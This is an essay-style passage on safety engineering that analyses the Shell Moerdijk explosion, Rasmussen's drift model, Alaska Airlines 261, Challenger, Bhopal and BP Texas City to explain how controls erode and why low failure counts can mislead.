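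The plant made ingredients for plastics. Workers had just replaced the catalyst in one of its units, as they did every three or four years, and operators were restarting the unit. They circulated liquid ethylbenzene through two reactors filled with catalyst pellets, then began to warm it. The liquid had to keep all the pellets wet so that it could carry heat away. This required a steady flow of ethylbenzene and enough nitrogen to spread it over the pellets.

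Nitrogen flowed at only 240 kilograms an hour, about half of the 475 that the designers had calculated. After the accident, Shell worked out that the reactors needed about 1,700, so an operator who had matched the design figure would still have supplied less than a third of what was necessary. The flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor was also unstable, and in the last hour it almost stopped twice. Some of the pellets dried out. Ethylbenzene began to react with the barium chromate in the pellets, and in the dry areas the heat could not escape. As those areas became hotter, ethylbenzene also reacted with copper oxide and released gas. The extra heat sped up the reactions further.

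At 22:16, the liquid in a vessel next to the second reactor rose above its limit. A protection system closed the line from the vessel to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of the flare. The system worked as its designers intended, but closing the line also trapped the gas. Half an hour later, the pressure in the reactor rose from a normal 7 bar to more than 93 bar within about two minutes. The pressure relief valves were inadequate because their designers had sized them for a different, slower problem.

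The conflict resembles the one between the train doors and the fire. Keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas escape are both sensible constraints, but the protection system enforced one at the expense of the other.

Leveson concludes that none of the physical controls failed until the vessels burst. That conclusion is less certain because the line to the flare, which had closed and reopened earlier that evening, closed again and stayed closed. The Board could not establish why there was no reset. Leveson treats this mainly as a missing automatic reset and says the software needs a close look. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, a one-page summary for chemical engineers, attributes it to the control board operator, who did not reset the line when the liquid level returned to normal.

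If the control system was supposed to reopen the line and didn't, a component failed, and "nothing failed" is too strong. If reopening it was the operator's job, whether anything failed depends on what the instructions required. An open line might have made a difference. In 2010, a similar runaway reaction at a Shell plant with the same design in Nanhai, China, did not end in an explosion, partly because the line to the flare was open early enough. Even so, a failed reset would not explain why the pellets were dry, why they reacted with the liquid, or why the relief valves were too small.

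### The operators and their instructions

In hindsight, the operators made several bad decisions. They started heating after about 45 minutes of circulation, but the catalyst needed hours to become thoroughly wet. The design documents limited heating to 30°C an hour, but the operators and a process engineer agreed on 50°C. At about 21:30, the panel operator thought the temperature was rising too slowly and added more heat. It then rose faster than even the agreed rate. Nobody intervened when alarms sounded.

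Leveson asks what the operators believed at the time. Their screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and the graphs were already unsteady. There were too few sensors to detect the hot spots. Alarms had sounded throughout the evening, as they had during earlier restarts, and the operators took them as a normal part of the process. The first alarm about the reactor's temperature came 23 seconds before the explosion, so they had almost no time to work out what it meant.

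Engineers had set up the automatic controls for normal production, so the operators also had to do much of the start-up by hand, adjusting flows that affected one another. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change, although a Shell safety report from 2000 required experienced operators. The unit had no emergency stop button, but it had manual shutdown switches. Leveson could find no explanation for why the operators did not use them.

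According to Shell, the operators followed the start-up procedures correctly. The procedures themselves were faulty. Operators had written the 2014 instructions from the 2011 version, which came from the 2007 version. Over the years, the writers had left out the heating rate and the nitrogen flow to concentrate on what they thought was essential. The design documents still contained figures for both, but the operators found those documents too detailed to follow. Staff at the Shell division that licensed the design then approved the instructions. Nobody had used Shell's own procedure for assessing changes to check whether the omissions were safe.

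An investigator who stopped at the operators would have had many errors to report. Leveson cites Rasmussen's explanation that investigations so often end there because it is hard to trace causes back through a human being. She still considers the control actions unsafe, because the heat was too much and came too early, and nobody gave the command to reopen the line. But training these two operators to be more careful would not have changed the screens or instructions for the next pair.

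### The catalyst and the inspectors

Everybody involved believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst. The belief was based on a 1977 test in which Shell heated the two together to 130°C and found no reaction. According to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk the report*, a summary by the Dutch engineering society KIVI, later changes to the plant and the catalyst made that result invalid.

Shell tested catalysts from three manufacturers in 1999 and 2000 and chose one from a new supplier. Those tests concentrated on normal production and did not include ethylbenzene. In 2011, the supplier changed its manufacturing process, and the catalyst then contained considerably more of a reactive form of chromium. The supplier did not alert Shell because the new product was still within the agreed specification. A careful reader of the product's safety sheet could have worked out the change. Shell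 did no laboratory tests for its 2014 risk review and assumed that the new catalyst had the same properties as the old one.

One of Shell's safety engineers later gave an account that agrees with this. According to KIVI's *Boom what happened*, she told a meeting of engineers that the company had not tested the reaction for runaway hazards because it considered the liquid inert.

Two earlier incidents had given warning. At Nanhai, the temperature rose hundreds of degrees above what the Moerdijk reactors were designed for. The operators there suspected ethylbenzene, but Shell's investigation blamed a hydrogen leak and recommended changes to the hydrogen system. Shell Moerdijk had its own runaway reaction in 1999. The company then added temperature safeguards but still maintained that a runaway could not happen in these reactors. The site's main measure of process safety was the number of leaks,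 which had been falling.

The inspectors were supposed to be a further level of control. They had limited time and staff, so they mainly checked that a company had the right procedures on paper and spot-checked whether it used them. Shell Moerdijk had about 350 procedures and a safety report of roughly 1,000 pages. It did well in these inspections, with only one recorded violation between 2010 and 2014. In five years, the inspectors looked only once at how the company identified hazards. They rated that work "moderate" and did not check later whether it had improved.

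A good rating could also reduce the number of inspections. The site ranked highest for risk among the 72 companies in the province covered by the major accident rules, but the authorities also considered the quality of a company's safety management when deciding how often to visit. A company with its documents in order could therefore get fewer visits, leaving inspectors less chance to discover that practice had departed from the documents. Leveson accepts that inspectors could not have been expected to find the chemical reaction, but argues that they could have noticed that the work instructions did not follow Shell's own format and that the company had not consistently assessed its changes.

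Leveson leaves questions of blame to the courts. *Shell fined €2.5 million for Moerdijk explosion* (NL Times, 2019) reports that a Dutch court found Shell had not done enough to prevent such an accident. The ruling also covered a later leak of toxic gas.

### A different definition of risk

The usual definition of risk combines the probability of a failure with the severity of its consequences. In the simplest version, analysts multiply the two for each possible accident and add up the results. STAMP defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints.

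Safety analysts who reviewed the Moerdijk plant in 1997 knew that an ethylbenzene explosion would be devastating, but they left it out of their calculations because they considered it so unlikely. Multiplying a huge loss by a probability of almost zero gives a small expected loss. From 2001, the unit no longer appeared in the site's risk analyses, so safety managers got the impression that it was relatively safe.

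An analyst using STAMP would ask what keeps the pressure below the reactor's limit while operators heat the reactor. In 2014, the controls were a set of relief valves meant for a different problem, a gas line that closed when the liquid level was high, and an operator who could not see how fast the temperature was rising. The analyst could have found all of this in the drawings, the screens and the work instructions, without knowing the probability of the reaction.

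This analyst might still not have persuaded anyone to pay for bigger valves. An engineer who was certain that the liquid was inert could have agreed with every point and replied that there was no pressure to control. STAMP also has no unit for the strength of a control, so analysts cannot use it to determine whether adding a temperature sensor reduces risk more than enlarging a valve. The advantage of the definition is that the weak controls remain in the analysis for others to question, even after a judgement of "very unlikely".

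### Is a bad requirement just another failure?

A reliability engineer may think this distinction is mostly about words. The designers of the lander's software failed to mention the leg signals, and Shell failed to test the new catalyst. An analyst could put either event at the bottom of a fault tree and assign it a probability.

Leveson and Thomas reply that there is no sensible number to put in the box. They give the example of a car rental company in Washington State that had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When the cars were carried on the state's ferries, the movement triggered the devices, and drivers could not get the cars off until tow trucks arrived. The device worked properly in every car. Nobody could have calculated a failure rate before the first crossing, because there had been no failures, and after it people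 could see what to change without one.

The reply goes too far as a claim about all software. A program with a fault gives wrong answers whenever it receives inputs that trigger the fault, and those inputs can arrive at random, which is why Butler and Finelli could discuss failure rates for programs. But their kind of test counts a failure only when the program gives a wrong answer, so somebody has to know the right one. A tester who compared the lander's program with its written requirements would have marked the engine shutdown as correct, so millions of such tests could have supported an excellent reliability figure even though the program was going to destroy the spacecraft.

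An engineer could still estimate, from judgement rather than data, a one in 20 chance that some important requirement is wrong. That estimate might justify paying for another review, but the reviewers could not use it to work out which requirement to examine. They also could not check it by counting past cases, because the next mistake may have little in common with the last one.

Moerdijk is a harder case for Leveson's side because there were earlier incidents to count. Two runaway reactions in a small group of similar plants that each restart only every few years would have suggested an uncomfortably high rate. Shell had a method for calculating that rate, but it had recorded the Nanhai reaction as a hydrogen problem, so the case most like the coming accident would have been counted in the wrong category.

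Calling the catalyst a failure does no harm if it leads somebody to test it. An FMEA was unlikely to prompt that test, because the analysts would have asked what would happen if the catalyst did not meet its specification, and the catalyst did meet it. To find the danger, they would have had to ask whether the specification was still good enough for a reactor full of warm ethylbenzene.

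## How controls weaken over years while everything seems to work

Shell's start-up instructions at Moerdijk lost important details over several rewrites. People make small changes like these in most workplaces, and many are improvements. Rasmussen tried to explain why such changes might move a workplace steadily towards an accident instead of cancelling out.

### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen represents an organisation's way of working as a point on a map with three boundaries. Beyond the boundary of economic failure, the organisation costs more to run than it can afford. Beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, people cannot or will not do the work. Beyond the boundary of acceptable performance, the way of working no longer keeps the hazard under control and an accident can follow.

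Managers push for efficiency, which moves the operating point away from economic failure. Staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from an unacceptable workload. Both have good reasons, but together they push the point towards the accident boundary. *Going Solid*, which applies the model to patient safety, adds that the point never stops moving because conditions keep changing.

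The movement comes from small local experiments. No instruction settles every detail of a job, so workers choose their own methods and timing, and keep the ones that help. Rasmussen compares these variations to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Without any pressure on the workers, the variations would go in all directions. But an operator at the chemical plant is more likely to make a habit of bypassing a troublesome valve than of adding an extra inspection, because the bypass visibly improves production that afternoon, while the inspection's only visible effect is a longer shift.

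Rule-breaking alone does not show that a workplace is dangerous. Rasmussen says that in practice nobody follows instructions to the letter, and points out that civil servants can strike by following every rule exactly.

The accident boundary is hard to see, partly because of defence in depth. If one layer of protection lapses, the others still hold and nothing visible happens. The boundary also depends on what other people have done. Bypassing one of two valves may be tolerable as long as the other works. If the maintenance crew has stopped testing the second valve, the bypass is much more dangerous, but neither the crew nor the people who bypassed the first valve can tell this from their own work.

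Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His diagram traces the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, trucks carried excess loads, and the ferry had too many passengers. Operations managers had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and put the crew under time pressure. Overloading a ferry is hard to call "locally reasonable", but moving a ship to another route is ordinary business. Rasmussen argues that nobody making these decisions could see how they combined.

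Organisations usually don't know where the accident boundary is, so they set a margin short of it. Cook (2015), in *Going Solid and Flirting With the Margin*, a set of slides for the heads of air traffic control organisations, describes approaching this margin as a signal that the operation needs attention. If people repeatedly cross the margin without an accident, they come to regard working beyond it as normal, and the signal weakens. The organisation then moves its margin closer to the accident boundary, which has not moved.

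Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but only while somebody keeps them going. Redesigning equipment to widen the margin may not last either. Rasmussen gives radar and anti-lock brakes as cases where people adapted to the extra protection and used it up. He prefers making the boundary visible and letting people practise working near it. This might also be more efficient, because a narrow margin with a known boundary could be safer than a wide one that shrinks unpredictably.

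The map has no scale, so a manager cannot use it to work out how many inspections the plant can safely drop. But it predicts that where people feel constant pressure to save money or effort and get little information about danger, most of their changes will reduce protection.

### How success justifies the next step

Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls this movement "drift into failure" and explains why good results encourage it. An airline can measure the money it saves by doing less maintenance, but it has no comparable measure of the safety it gives up. If the aircraft keep landing safely, the saving looks justified, and people perceive less risk and accept a smaller margin. If flights remain safe with that margin, it becomes the starting point for the next reduction.

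A record without accidents can be weak evidence that a procedure is safe. By the rule for tests without failures, 300 accident-free uses of a new procedure support only the claim that its accident rate is below about one in 100. If the organisation then relaxes the procedure again, those 300 uses were of a procedure it no longer follows. An organisation that keeps relaxing its procedures can therefore go years without an accident and still know little about how safe its current procedure is.

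Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, an MD-80 that crashed into the Pacific in January 2000, killing all 88 people on board. A nut moving along a screw controlled the angle of the horizontal tail. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wore away, and when it failed the pilots could no longer control the aircraft.

Mechanics protected the thread by greasing it and by periodically measuring the play between nut and screw. Both intervals grew:

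| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987–88 | 1,000 | About 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | No change |
| 1994 | 1,600 | No change |
| 1996 | About 2,550 | About 9,550 |

The greasing interval more than tripled after 1985, but no single step lengthened it by more than 60 per cent. Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators had developed the maintenance standards, and the regulator accepted the changes to the wear checks.

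Some of the increase in flight hours between wear checks may not have been anybody's decision. From 1988 the airline scheduled the checks by the calendar, with no limit on flight hours. By 1996 it had lengthened the interval from 26 months to 30, or 15 per cent, but the flight hours between checks had risen by 49 per cent, which implies the aircraft were also flying more each month.

At the last wear check, in 1997, the play was exactly at the permitted limit of 0.040 inches. The rules were unclear about what to do, and the airline had no replacement parts in stock at that base. Six days later, after a second, better reading, the airline returned the aircraft to service. Nobody had to record these measurements, so the airline had no series of readings to show how fast the thread was wearing.

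Dekker goes too far when he describes all this as normal people doing normal work and says that they broke no rules. The recovered screw showed no evidence of adequate greasing at the previous scheduled service, and the airline had made its own tool for the wear check, which fell far short of the manufacturer's specification. A missed greasing is a failure in the ordinary sense, but drift made it more serious. One missed greasing leaves the screw without fresh grease for 700 hours when the interval is 350 hours, and for 5,100 hours when the interval is 2,550.

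Dekker also points out that mechanics had no reason to report conditions they worked in every night, which is partly why the change did not appear in incident statistics.

### Simulating the drift

Rasmussen's account is a diagram and an argument, which leaves open whether the pressures he describes would produce the movement he expects. Morrison and Wears (2017) tested this in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a conference paper followed by a journal version in 2021. They built a system dynamics model, which simulates quantities that change over time and affect one another, and put a safety system under pressure to improve its performance. They report that the model reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen predicted in a variety of scenarios, including operation at very high risk of catastrophic failure. This shows that his account is coherent, but it is weaker evidence that real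 organisations work the same way.

*The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (Bhardwaj and Akkermans, 2024) simulates an operator, such as an airline, and its regulator, focusing on the effect of success. Most of the model's quantities run from 0 to 1, and the equations are in a supplement, *Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*.

Early in the life of a new technology, common failures teach people how to prevent them, so failures become rarer. Both the operator and the regulator then perceive less risk. The regulator comes to trust the operator and cooperates with it in reducing the buffer, the capacity to stop a dangerous event from becoming a disaster. With the model's standard values, the equations simplify to:

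- cooperation = 0.5 × trust ÷ 0.8
- desired buffer = 1 − cooperation

Trust starts at 0.1, which gives a desired buffer of about 0.94. Complete trust would lower it to 0.375. The actual buffer follows the desired one with a delay.

Meanwhile, the operator gives up some safety for productivity, and the industry's standards go out of date. The model combines the two in a safety gap:

- safety gap = 1 − (operator's safety level × industry's safety level)

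If both levels fall from 0.7 to 0.5, the gap grows from 0.51 to 0.75. The likelihood of a dangerous event rises and falls with the gap, and a disaster occurs when that likelihood exceeds the buffer.

In the standard run, a whistleblower speaks out around month 52, but too late to prevent a disaster around month 64. The industry then reviews its practices, and safety improves sharply. The drive for reform dies out about 30 months later, and the improvement begins to erode.

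Bhardwaj and Akkermans raised and lowered each of the 12 most influential constants by 10 per cent. A disaster happened in all 24 runs, though sometimes earlier or later. When they reduced the normal level of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.3 or below, no disaster happened within the ten simulated years.

The model's constants were chosen to make it behave like cases such as Alaska Airlines, so its timing is not independent evidence for drift. The 24 runs do show that the disaster does not depend on the exact value of any one constant. But the result about cooperation follows from an equation in which more cooperation always means a smaller buffer. A real regulator that works closely with an airline may also learn things that a distant one would miss.

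With the standard values, one equation makes the rate at which the operator trades safety for productivity proportional to the frequency of common failures. Contrary to the usual account, fewer failures therefore slow this part of the decline, but in the model they also do harm by shrinking the buffer and slowing the revision of standards. Standards take about 44 months to catch up with what engineers know at 0.27 failures a month, roughly the starting rate, and 120 months at 0.1.

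### Challenger and the shuttle's waivers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch *Challenger* and introduced the term "normalisation of deviance". Security Decision Science's *Normalization of Deviance* summarises this as people coming to accept repeated violations of a limit because nothing bad has followed. Earlier shuttle flights had survived the erosion of their O-rings, so NASA began to treat that erosion as normal.

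According to Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), engineers and managers followed the procedures as they accepted O-ring erosion. They discussed it in formal reviews, ran tests, and recorded why they considered the risk acceptable. Each acceptance then served as a precedent, so they came to expect a result that had first surprised them. This account is more uncomfortable than the common story of managers who broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

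The physicist Richard Feynman criticised one of these arguments in his appendix to the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the accident. On one flight, gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion reached a full radius, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. A safety factor normally describes the extra load a part can carry before anything goes wrong, and here something had already gone wrong for reasons nobody fully understood.

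Critics of NASA often add, correctly, that most of the shuttle's critical components had waivers, which are formal permission to fly with something that does not meet a requirement. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003, counted 4,222 components in the most critical categories, of which 3,233 (77 per cent) had waivers.

The number of waivers is weaker evidence of drift than it seems, because NASA granted waivers when it could not redesign or replace a component, and many of them may describe limitations that the shuttle had from the start. Showing drift would require counting the waivers year by year and separating the old limitations from newly accepted problems. Stronger evidence from the same report is that NASA had left more than 36 per cent of the waivers unreviewed for ten years. Over 1,100 decisions to accept a risk therefore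 depended on reasoning that nobody had checked for a decade, while the shuttles aged.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid with a fairly low boiling point, killing thousands of people. Water had got into a storage tank and started a reaction that heated the liquid and turned it into gas. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide.

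Leveson describes the storage tank's controls in *Engineering a Safer World*. The operating manual required a refrigeration unit to keep the liquid at or below 5°C, and an alarm was supposed to sound at 11°C. The company switched the refrigeration off to save money, and the liquid was then usually at nearly 20°C. Managers raised the alarm threshold to 20°C, and staff stopped recording the tank's temperature.

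Raising the threshold was an understandable response to the previous change, because an alarm set at 11°C would have sounded continuously in a tank at nearly 20°C, and operators would have learned to ignore it. But the old setting was useful because it revealed that the cooling was not working. At the new setting, the loss of cooling no longer triggered the alarm, and without temperature records operators had no other easy way to notice a gradual rise. Security Decision Science describes the same pattern in computer security, where staff raise alert thresholds to reduce noise until the alerts no longer detect anything meaningful. An AI developer could do the same with the alerts from its monitoring systems.

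Other safeguards were unavailable or inadequate that night. The flare tower, which should have burned off escaping gas, was out of service for repairs. The scrubber, which should have neutralised the gas, was on standby and too small for a release of this size. The water sprays could not reach the height where the gas came out.

An analyst should not have treated these safeguards as independent, because falling sales had put the whole plant under pressure to cut costs. The company's budget was the kind of shared cause that the beta-factor model is meant to represent.

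Union Carbide has long maintained that a worker deliberately put the water into the tank, which others dispute. Who is right makes little difference to Rasmussen's argument that, in a plant whose defences have degraded this far, preventing one trigger would probably only have delayed the accident until another occurred. That is plausible here, because water could have entered the tank in several ways, but nobody can test it.

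People can sometimes see part of the boundary, as some did at Bhopal. A Union Carbide team audited the plant in 1982 and reported several of the problems that later contributed to the accident, including the weak water sprays. The plant did not make the changes the team recommended.

### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Investigators choose these cases because they ended in disaster, then work backwards through the records to find the decisions that reduced protection. A sceptic could say that the records of almost any organisation would contain similar decisions. Airlines regularly lengthen maintenance intervals, often on good evidence, and investigators rarely study the airlines that have no accident afterwards.

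Suppose there are 1,000 chemical plants and ten have a major accident. Investigators find that nine of the ten had repeatedly cut back on maintenance. Whether this matters depends on the other 990:

| | If 900 of the 1,000 plants cut back | If 300 of the 1,000 plants cut back |
|---|---|---|
| Accident rate among plants that cut back | 9 in 900, or 1% | 9 in 300, or 3% |
| Accident rate among the others | 1 in 100, or 1% | 1 in 700, or 0.14% |

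Cutting back makes no difference in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it goes with an accident rate 21 times higher. The ten accident reports would look the same in both cases.

The *Challenger* launch is a real example of this mistake. Before the launch, engineers discussed whether cold weather made O-ring damage more likely. The Rogers Commission found no clear link to temperature when it compared only the flights with damage. When it included the undamaged flights, it found that damage was more common in the cold. Three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or above had suffered damage, as had all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. Researchers who study only accidents similarly leave out the cases where no accident happened.

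Dekker recognises that hindsight makes the holes in an organisation's defences easy to find after an accident, and he asks why people did not see them as holes at the time. He answers that each step was too small to stand out from normal work. This explains why nobody stopped the drift, but it also strengthens the case for scepticism. If people inside an organisation cannot distinguish dangerous drift from harmless adaptation, the theory needs another way to tell them apart before it can help prevent an accident.

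Defenders of the theory can fairly reply that the changes were on record before the accidents, even if hindsight can exaggerate how obvious the danger was. Alaska Airlines' dated maintenance schedules recorded the number of hours between greasings, and Union Carbide's auditors wrote their report more than two years before the gas escaped.

A control can be weak even if no accident follows. If operators have bypassed one of two valves, the plant has lost a layer of protection even if the pressure never surges. Engineers can make this judgment when they understand the physical process well enough to say what the control does. The effect of a shorter safety meeting is harder to judge, because the cut may have removed either a useful check or just half an hour of repetition.

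Some researchers have applied Rasmussen's model to ordinary work rather than to cases chosen because something went wrong. *Visualizing healthcare system variability and resilience* follows patients' movements after discharge from a Swedish psychiatric clinic and uses the model to show how normal work varies under competing goals. A study of one clinic cannot show whether organisations that move towards a boundary have more accidents than those that don't.

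To find that out, researchers could select a large number of similar organisations in advance and record every change to their controls, including the changes that strengthened them. But major accidents are rare. If 1,000 plants have one accident a year between them, a ten-year study would cover only about ten accidents. Studying more frequent outcomes would give an answer sooner. For example, airlines with different greasing intervals could compare how fast the threads on their aircraft wear.

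Another method would be a blind test using past accidents. Researchers would collect an organisation's records up to the day before an accident, mix them with records from similar organisations that had no accident, and ask assessors to pick out the organisations in danger. The assessors must not know the outcomes or recognise the cases. If they did no better than chance, drift would still describe how some accidents developed, but safety managers would have little reason to treat it as a warning.

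## Why failure counts can stay low while risk rises

A count of accidents, injuries or defects can stay low, or even fall, while the controls behind it get worse, so low and steady figures are only sometimes a good reason for reassurance. Protective layers can hide one another's decline. The people who do the counting may be part of the control that is weakening, the count may cover the wrong kind of event, and somebody's bonus may depend on keeping it low.

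### Layers that hide one another's decline

Imagine an oil refinery with 1,000 dangerous situations a year, such as a vessel filling too fast. An operator should notice each one and correct it. If the operator misses it, an automatic system should shut the unit down, and if that fails too, relief valves should release the pressure safely. Suppose that each of these three layers misses one situation in 100, and that the misses are independent. The expected number of explosions a year is then:

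1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001

The refinery can expect one explosion in 1,000 years. Now suppose that the company cuts back on training, testing and maintenance, and every layer's miss rate doubles each year:

| Year | Miss rate of each layer | Expected explosions | Chance of an explosion that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 4% | 0.064 | 6% |
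| 4 | 8% | 0.512 | 40% |

In the third year, each of the three layers is four times as likely to miss a situation as it was in the first, so the risk is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as high. Yet the expected number of explosions over the three years is only 0.073, so there is about a 93 per cent chance that none happens. The chance of an explosion in the fourth year alone is 40 per cent.

A manager learns very little from three years without an explosion. The chance of three such years is 99.7 per cent if miss rates stay at 1 per cent, and still 93 per cent if they are doubling. Someone who first thought steady and doubling rates equally likely should now put the chance of steady rates at 52 per cent. By the 3/n rule, three years without an explosion show only that the average rate is probably less than about one explosion a year.

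Doubling every year is fast, and real layers do not all weaken at the same rate. But slower erosion mostly lengthens the period without an explosion. If each miss rate grew by 26 per cent a year, the risk would double annually and would be 64 times higher in the seventh year than in the first. The refinery would have an 88 per cent chance of reaching the end of that seventh year without an explosion.

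Adding a layer has a similar effect. With a fourth layer whose chance of failure also starts at 1 per cent and doubles each year, the chance of an explosion is still about 4 per cent in the fourth year, then jumps to 48 per cent in the fifth. The extra layer delays the danger by roughly a year, and the company enters the dangerous year with a longer clean record.

These figures quantify Rasmussen's point that a lapse in one layer of defence has no visible effect while the others hold. He expects defences to weaken systematically wherever pressure to cut costs dominates, so several may have been weak for years before an accident.

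This is not a reason to have fewer layers. With only the operator to protect it, the refinery would have ten explosions in the first year. Everyone would notice if that number doubled, but even ten would be unacceptable.

### When the weakening control does the counting

An explosion is hard to overlook, but many safety figures count problems that someone has to find first, and the person looking for them is often one of the controls.

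Suppose programmers at a software company introduce 20 serious defects a week. A reviewer finds and records 16 of them, and the other four reach customers. The company then gives the reviewer more code to read in the same number of hours, and the reviewer finds only ten of the 20. Recorded defects have fallen by 38 per cent, which looks like an improvement, but ten defects now reach customers each week, two and a half times as many as before.

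The number of defects recorded is the actual number multiplied by the share found, so a manager who sees only the recorded number cannot tell which of the two has changed. The reviewer would also have recorded ten a week if the programmers had cut their defects to 12 or 13 and the reviewer had still found 80 per cent of them.

A steady count can also hide rising risk. If the programmers start making 32 defects a week and the reviewer catches only half of them, the recorded count stays at 16 while the number reaching customers rises from 4 to 16. A count can also rise because reviewing has improved. A reviewer who found 95 per cent of the original 20 defects would record 19, and a manager who treated every increase as a deterioration would penalise that improvement.

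To separate the two quantities, the company needs information from outside the reviewer's own record. It can plant known defects and see how many the reviewer finds, or it can use customers' complaints, though these arrive late. Counts can also be too low because incidents are discovered late. If an AI developer discovers an incident months after it happened, managers spent those months relying on a count that left it out.

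### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how they pumped flammable liquid into the 52-metre tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed the level falling while the tower was overfilling, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, relief valves opened, and the liquid ran into a drum whose stack vented to the open air. It shot out of the stack and formed a vapour cloud, which a diesel truck idling nearby probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers and injured 180 people.

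Components did fail at Texas City, and staff had reported faults in the level indicator before the start-up. The case is useful here because of the number BP's managers were watching.

BP set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) on the Chemical Safety Board's recommendation. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, chaired it, and Leveson was one of its 11 members. The Panel distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns the release of dangerous materials or energy, which can kill many people at once, including neighbours of the plant.

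BP's main measure was the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year. The official American version leaves out deaths, but BP included them and counted each the same as any other recordable injury. Three people died at the site in 2004, and in July of that year the refinery's managers reported their best rate ever to a visiting senior executive.

Other figures were getting worse. The Chemical Safety Board reported that incidents in which material escaped from the equipment holding it rose 52 per cent, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. By August 2004, Texas City accounted for more than 90 per cent of the year's financial losses from process safety incidents across BP's refineries.

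As in the reviewer example, better reporting might have caused the rise from 399 to 607. But it probably doesn't explain all of it, because the refinery had a poor record of reporting, and its equipment was also available less of the time. A site business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within the next 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever".

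The vice-president responsible for health and safety in BP's refining business told investigators that senior executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but held back because the injury rate had improved. The American workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so it paid less attention to plants at risk of rare disasters.

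The Safety Review Panel concluded that BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety at all five of its American refineries, and that this created "a false sense of confidence". It found significant weaknesses in process safety culture at all five, including the four that had not had the explosion. This helps to answer the objection that investigators find fault wherever there has been a disaster. But because those four refineries had similar weaknesses and did not explode, the Panel's findings cannot show how much the weaknesses raised the risk.

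Leveson writes that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk before the major process accidents of recent decades. That fits Moerdijk, where the number of leaks had been falling. It fits Texas City less well, because escapes of material there rose by half in two years and BP tracked them without acting on them. In her defence, managers would have seen from a site-wide total that the refinery was deteriorating, but not that they should look at this tower or its stack.

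More specific records would have done that. The stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the level instrument's range. In nearly half of the start-ups, it stayed there for over an hour. The refinery's computers had stored the readings, but managers did not review them.

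### Heinrich's triangle

BP's managers had a respectable basis for their approach. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, proposed that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar accidents cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many have concluded that reducing the number of accidents at the base will also reduce the number of major injuries.

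This is plausible when the same kind of accident can end in different ways. A worker who slips on a ladder may catch a rung, sprain an ankle or die, and luck decides much of the difference. Fewer slips should then mean fewer deaths from slipping. But Heinrich's proposal applies to "similar" accidents. A slip on a ladder does not lead to an overfilled tower, so the refinery has at least two triangles, and shrinking the base of one does not change the other.

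A combined injury count can hide an increase in the more dangerous kind of accident. Suppose a site has 100 injuries a year, 98 from slips, falls and vehicles and two from chemical leaks. A safety campaign halves the 98 to 49, while neglected maintenance doubles the injuries from leaks to four. The total falls from 100 to 53. Managers would probably celebrate, even though the increase is in leaks, which can grow into a disaster.

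Texas City's managers ran a campaign of this kind. In 2001 they claimed that unsafe acts caused 90 per cent of the refinery's injuries, and asked workers to participate more in a programme of observing one another at work. The expanded programme produced 48,000 observations in 2004. According to the Chemical Safety Board, it did not typically examine management decisions or anything related to process safety.

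It is harder to say how well minor injuries predict disasters in general. The Chemical Safety Board quotes Trevor Kletz, an expert on process safety, who wrote that many of the companies whose accidents he described had very low rates of injuries causing lost working time. His observation shows that a company with a low injury rate can still have a disaster, but it can't show that the two are unrelated, because he started from companies that had had accidents.

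A company that neglects training and repairs may injure more people and also run a greater risk of explosion. But managers who concentrate on the injury rate itself can lower it by making people hold handrails and wear seat belts, without reducing the risk of explosion. Consultants who surveyed Texas City shortly before the explosion reported that workers thought their managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophe.

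### When people are paid to keep the count low

In 2003 and 2004, half of the bonus formula at Texas City depended on cost and a tenth on safety. The only safety measure in it was the injury rate.

A reward like this can work as intended. Neither investigation suggests that BP falsified its injury rate, and the Safety Review Panel credits it with a significant improvement in personal safety. But a manager can also lower a count by discouraging reporting or reclassifying events.

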